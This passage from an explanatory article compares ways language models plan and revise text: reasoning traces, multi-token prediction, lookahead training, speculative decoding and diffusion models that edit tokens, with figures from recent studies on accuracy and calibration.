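The content of the trace helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man if it answered without writing a trace, but when it wrote one, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers extracted the facts from the trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly, but when given filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of facts like these helped more than filler.

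The model recalls these facts itself, and some are false. On the first set, 41.4 per cent of traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. Among traces for the same question, those with a false fact still led to a right answer less often, but the difference appears to have been smaller.

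A trace can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared trivia answers from the same Qwen3 models with and without a trace. The last two columns of the table are derived from its figures.

| Model | Right without a trace | Right with a trace | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers spoiled |
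|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.8% | 46.1% | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.2% | 56.4% | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 26% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.2% | 65.1% | 26% | 10% |

When right answers became wrong, the traces often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". The word "Wait", which helped Tsui's models correct themselves, can thus also start a harmful revision. Some answers might have changed between any two runs anyway, so the trace may not have caused every correction or new error.

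The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task and the prompt. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), switching reasoning on raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for a Hunyuan model. When the prompt contained misleading information, the gain shrank to 2 or 3 points for Qwen and sometimes became a loss for Hunyuan. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four character-level tasks that it already did nearly perfectly.

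Switching off a model's reasoning trace doesn't always stop it from reasoning in writing. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models and found that the switch worked well on yes/no questions but less well on open-ended ones, where models often reasoned in the visible reply instead. Comparing results with the trace on and off may therefore understate what written reasoning contributes to open-ended tasks.

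### Learning to predict several tokens

Multi-token prediction changes how a network learns, but not necessarily how it writes. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, added extra output layers, called heads, to a transformer. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after it, and so on. With n heads, the training loss is

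L = −Σₜ Σᵢ ln pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁ … xₜ)

where i runs from 1 to n. After "Someone who handles financial records is", one head has to predict "an" and another "accountant". All the heads read the same hidden state, so training pushes the network to represent the noun before the article appears. Once training is over, developers can discard the extra heads and let the model write in the usual loop.

A 13-billion-parameter model trained to predict several tokens at once solved 12 per cent more problems on one coding test and 17 per cent more on another than a comparable model trained only on the next token. The smallest models trained this way did worse than their next-token counterparts. Models with 7 billion parameters gained nothing on six standard multiple-choice tests, and predicting four tokens slightly lowered their scores.

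The gains can be much larger on tasks that require planning. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) returned to Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding problem. They also tested models on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and on a logic task in which it chooses true or false for each variable so that every condition holds.

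| Task | Trained on the next token | Trained on several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Path-finding with two paths | 50% | 100% (two tokens) |
| Countdown | 60.3% | 64.9% (seven tokens) |
| Logic task | 10.4% | 87.5% (seven tokens) |

During testing, all the models wrote one token at a time using only the first head. So a transformer that writes this way can choose the right path before its first step, and the 50 per cent score was a result of training.

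Huang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, training with the extra head makes the first layer attend to the goal, after which the second layer finds the point that leads there. The network thus learns to search backwards internally, which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could do only when they wrote the path in reverse. In a version of the task where the path branches at every point, the shortcut those models had learned doesn't work. Models trained to predict several tokens still did better there in most settings, so their advantage doesn't come only from blocking the shortcut.

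Training models to predict extra tokens can help less when there is more training data. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), models planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Predicting a second token raised accuracy from 45.6 to 51.3 per cent with the smallest training set, but only from 77.9 to 79.3 per cent with the largest. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that predicting extra tokens during training made models worse at predicting the very next token of stories, and cautioned that the models may learn only what helps them predict a few tokens ahead.

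### Putting the future into the training text

Developers can also train a network to look ahead by changing its training text. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered half of the training examples by copying a later part of the text to an earlier place and putting special markers around it. If the correct path is 5, 40, 7, 22, 9, the altered example might read "5, (7, 22), 40, 7, 22, 9". The network has to predict 7 before it has seen 40, so it can't just follow the arrow from the previous point.

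The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on path-finding problems. In one test, it wrote the path directly. In the other, the software inserted the opening marker, and the model wrote its own intermediate goal before the path.

| Problem | Ordinary training | Altered training, path only | Altered training, own goal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths, length 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 paths, length 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
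| 20 paths, length 5 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 paths, length 10 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

The model had learned to look ahead on short paths without writing anything down, but on long paths it needed to write a goal first, which served as a very short reasoning trace.

The method did not improve ordinary story writing. When a user supplied a sentence for the story to reach, GPT-4, used as the judge, chose the new model's stories over those of a prompted ordinary model 76.5 per cent of the time. When no such sentence was supplied, it chose them 40.4 per cent of the time. Thankaraj and colleagues conclude that the method does not harm unguided stories, but the 95 per cent interval for that figure, 36.2 to 44.5 per cent, is below 50 per cent.

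### Guessing ahead to save time

Speculative decoding produces several tokens per step of a large model without changing how likely that model is to write any given text. A small, fast model proposes a few tokens. The large model then computes its probabilities for all those positions in one forward pass, which is possible because the proposed tokens are already in its input. The software checks the proposed tokens from left to right, replaces the first one it rejects, and discards the rest.

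The acceptance rule keeps the output probabilities exactly equal to the large model's. If the small model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software always accepts the token when p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model proposes too rarely, with probability proportional to p − q. The table applies this rule to the Australian example.

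| Token | Small model (q) | Large model (p) | Proposed and accepted | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The totals equal the large model's own probabilities. The same holds at every later position, so the distribution over whole replies doesn't change either. The small model's guesses affect the speed but give the large model no new way to plan or revise.

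A network trained to predict several tokens at once can draft them itself. Gloeckle and colleagues did this with the extra heads of a 7-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding. On code, an average of 2.5 of every three drafted tokens matched the first head's predictions, and the model generated text three times as fast. The hidden state therefore often contained enough information to predict the model's next few tokens, although code is unusually predictable and the heads had been trained for this task.

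### Filling in masked text

A text diffusion model doesn't have to write from left to right. During training, the software hides some tokens in a human-written text behind masks, and the network learns to predict them from the words on both sides. To write, the system starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several passes. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion (2025) as a demonstration of fast generation at commercial quality.

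*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent open model of this kind from Ant Group. The model divides a reply into blocks and writes them in order, but it can fill the positions within a block in any order and several at a time. In each pass, the network predicts a token for every masked position, and the software fills in the tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold.

Suppose two positions remain to be filled after "Someone who handles financial records is". For the second, the network gives "bookkeeper" a probability of 0.4, "accountant" 0.35 and "auditor" 0.25, so for the first it gives "an" 0.6 and "a" 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the software fills in only "an". On the next pass, the probability of "accountant" rises to 0.35 / 0.6 = 0.58, so the result is "an accountant". With a threshold of 0.35, the software fills both positions at once with the most probable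 token for each, and the result is "an bookkeeper".

An ordinary model would rarely make this mistake, because the article is already in its input when it predicts the noun. Bie and colleagues acknowledge that filling positions in parallel causes more errors than writing one token at a time. The errors also make the network less confident on later passes, which slows it down.

### Freezing a token or changing it

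In the conventional design, a token is final once it replaces a mask, so "an bookkeeper" would remain. LLaDA2.1 can also edit tokens already in place by making a new prediction for their positions on each pass. If a different token is now the most probable and its probability is above a second threshold, the software swaps it in. With "bookkeeper" in place, the network might give "a" a probability of 0.95 at the first position. If the threshold were 0.9, "an" would become "a". The noun would then have determined the article even though both appeared in the same pass.

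In the basic setting, LLaDA2.1 can edit only the current block. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes how the software freezes a finished block and uses it as context for the next one. An optional setting also lets the model revise earlier blocks. Across ten tests, this setting raised the average score from 70.7 to 72.7 for the 100-billion-parameter version and from 57.6 to 58.2 for the 16-billion-parameter version, but slightly reduced speed.

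*Targeted Remasking* proposes turning a doubtful token back into a mask instead of replacing it immediately. The network can then remove the token before it has a better one, and the removed token no longer influences the predictions for its neighbours.

The table compares the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 with its predecessor and with Qwen3-30B, an autoregressive model, using Bie and colleagues' own tests. The fast mode has a low threshold for filling masks and relies on editing to correct mistakes.

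| Test | Qwen3-30B | LLaDA2.0 | LLaDA2.1, fast mode | LLaDA2.1, careful mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.1 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| Trivia | 65.6 | 66.9 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 91.0 | 82.3 | 84.2 | 88.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 46.4 | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| Tokens per forward pass | 1 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

LLaDA2.1 matches the autoregressive model on average but has more than three times as many parameters. Its clearest advantage is that it produces more tokens per pass. The improvement over LLaDA2.0 can't all be credited to editing, because the developers also added reinforcement learning.

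Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, points out that LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by replacing random wrong tokens. When it writes, however, the errors it has to fix are its own, which are fluent and which it predicted with high confidence. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found the same problem when they planted errors in arithmetic and Sudoku solutions. The smaller version of LLaDA2.1 sometimes reasoned correctly and then copied the last digit of the answer wrongly, and it sometimes corrected itself too much before short factual answers. Yao trained it further on errors from its own drafts, which generally raised accuracy and reduced editing.

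Each pass of a diffusion model predicts from the current text, so a choice that isn't in the text doesn't carry over to the next pass. To host Hangman, the model would need to keep the secret word in a private note, just as an autoregressive model does.

### Backtracking by writing more

An autoregressive model can learn to abandon a line of reasoning but can't erase the text. It writes that the approach has failed and tries another, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it noticed the wrong overtime rate. The failed attempt stays in the context, where it can help the model avoid repeating the mistake or mislead it again.

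*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary assistants from seven model families. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of responses, compared with 3 to 15 per cent for the others. They also acknowledged uncertainty in 25 to 85 per cent of responses, compared with 4 to 28 per cent for the others.

Training a model to reason appears to matter more than prompting it to reason. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning consistently improved factual recall in models trained to reason. Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason could reach more right answers but gave them less reliably. The two groups also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to reason.

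### A whole draft is not a sound judgement

A system can check a complete draft only if it holds the text back until the draft is finished. These designs differ in how much they can review and change.

| Design | Complete draft before release | Can change words already written |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply, sent as the model writes it | No | No |
| Reasoning trace | Yes, if the model writes a full answer there | No, but the reply can differ from the trace |
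| Multi-token training or speculative decoding | No | No |
| Diffusion that freezes each finished block | Only the current block | Only if it allows editing |
| Diffusion that can edit all blocks | Yes, if the service withholds the text | Yes |

A model can also review a whole draft without using diffusion. A service could withhold an ordinary reply, ask the model to review it, and send a second version.

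Whichever design a system uses, it still has to recognise which parts of the draft are wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that reasoning models corrected themselves more than ordinary assistants, but their confidence was no better calibrated. On a mathematics test, 66.1 per cent of the reasoning models' responses showed calibrated confidence, compared with 67.9 per cent of the ordinary assistants'.

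Diffusion doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones either. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) compared Google's DiffusionGemma with a matching autoregressive Gemma 4 model. Their accuracy was similar. DiffusionGemma scored 66 to 73 per cent in school mathematics and 93 to 96 per cent on factual questions, while the Gemma 4 model scored 70 and 97 per cent. DiffusionGemma's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in mathematics but not on the factual questions. However, the test used only about 30 prompts of each kind, and with so few factual errors it could easily have missed a real difference in confidence.

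*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives a clearer example of an error that more writing did not fix. It tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B evaluate sources, some of which contained impossible statistics. The impossible statistics changed the models' scores by no more than 0.03 compared with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off. Reasoning traces gave the models room to check the numbers but did not make them more sensitive to the errors.

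Outside evidence can supply what the model's own review lacks. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check the facts in its own traces, then calculated how accurate the answers would be if a system kept only some traces. Keeping only traces that stated at least one fact would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 56.9 to 58.4 per cent on the other. Keeping only those whose facts were all correct would raise it further, to 31.3 and 59.8 per cent.
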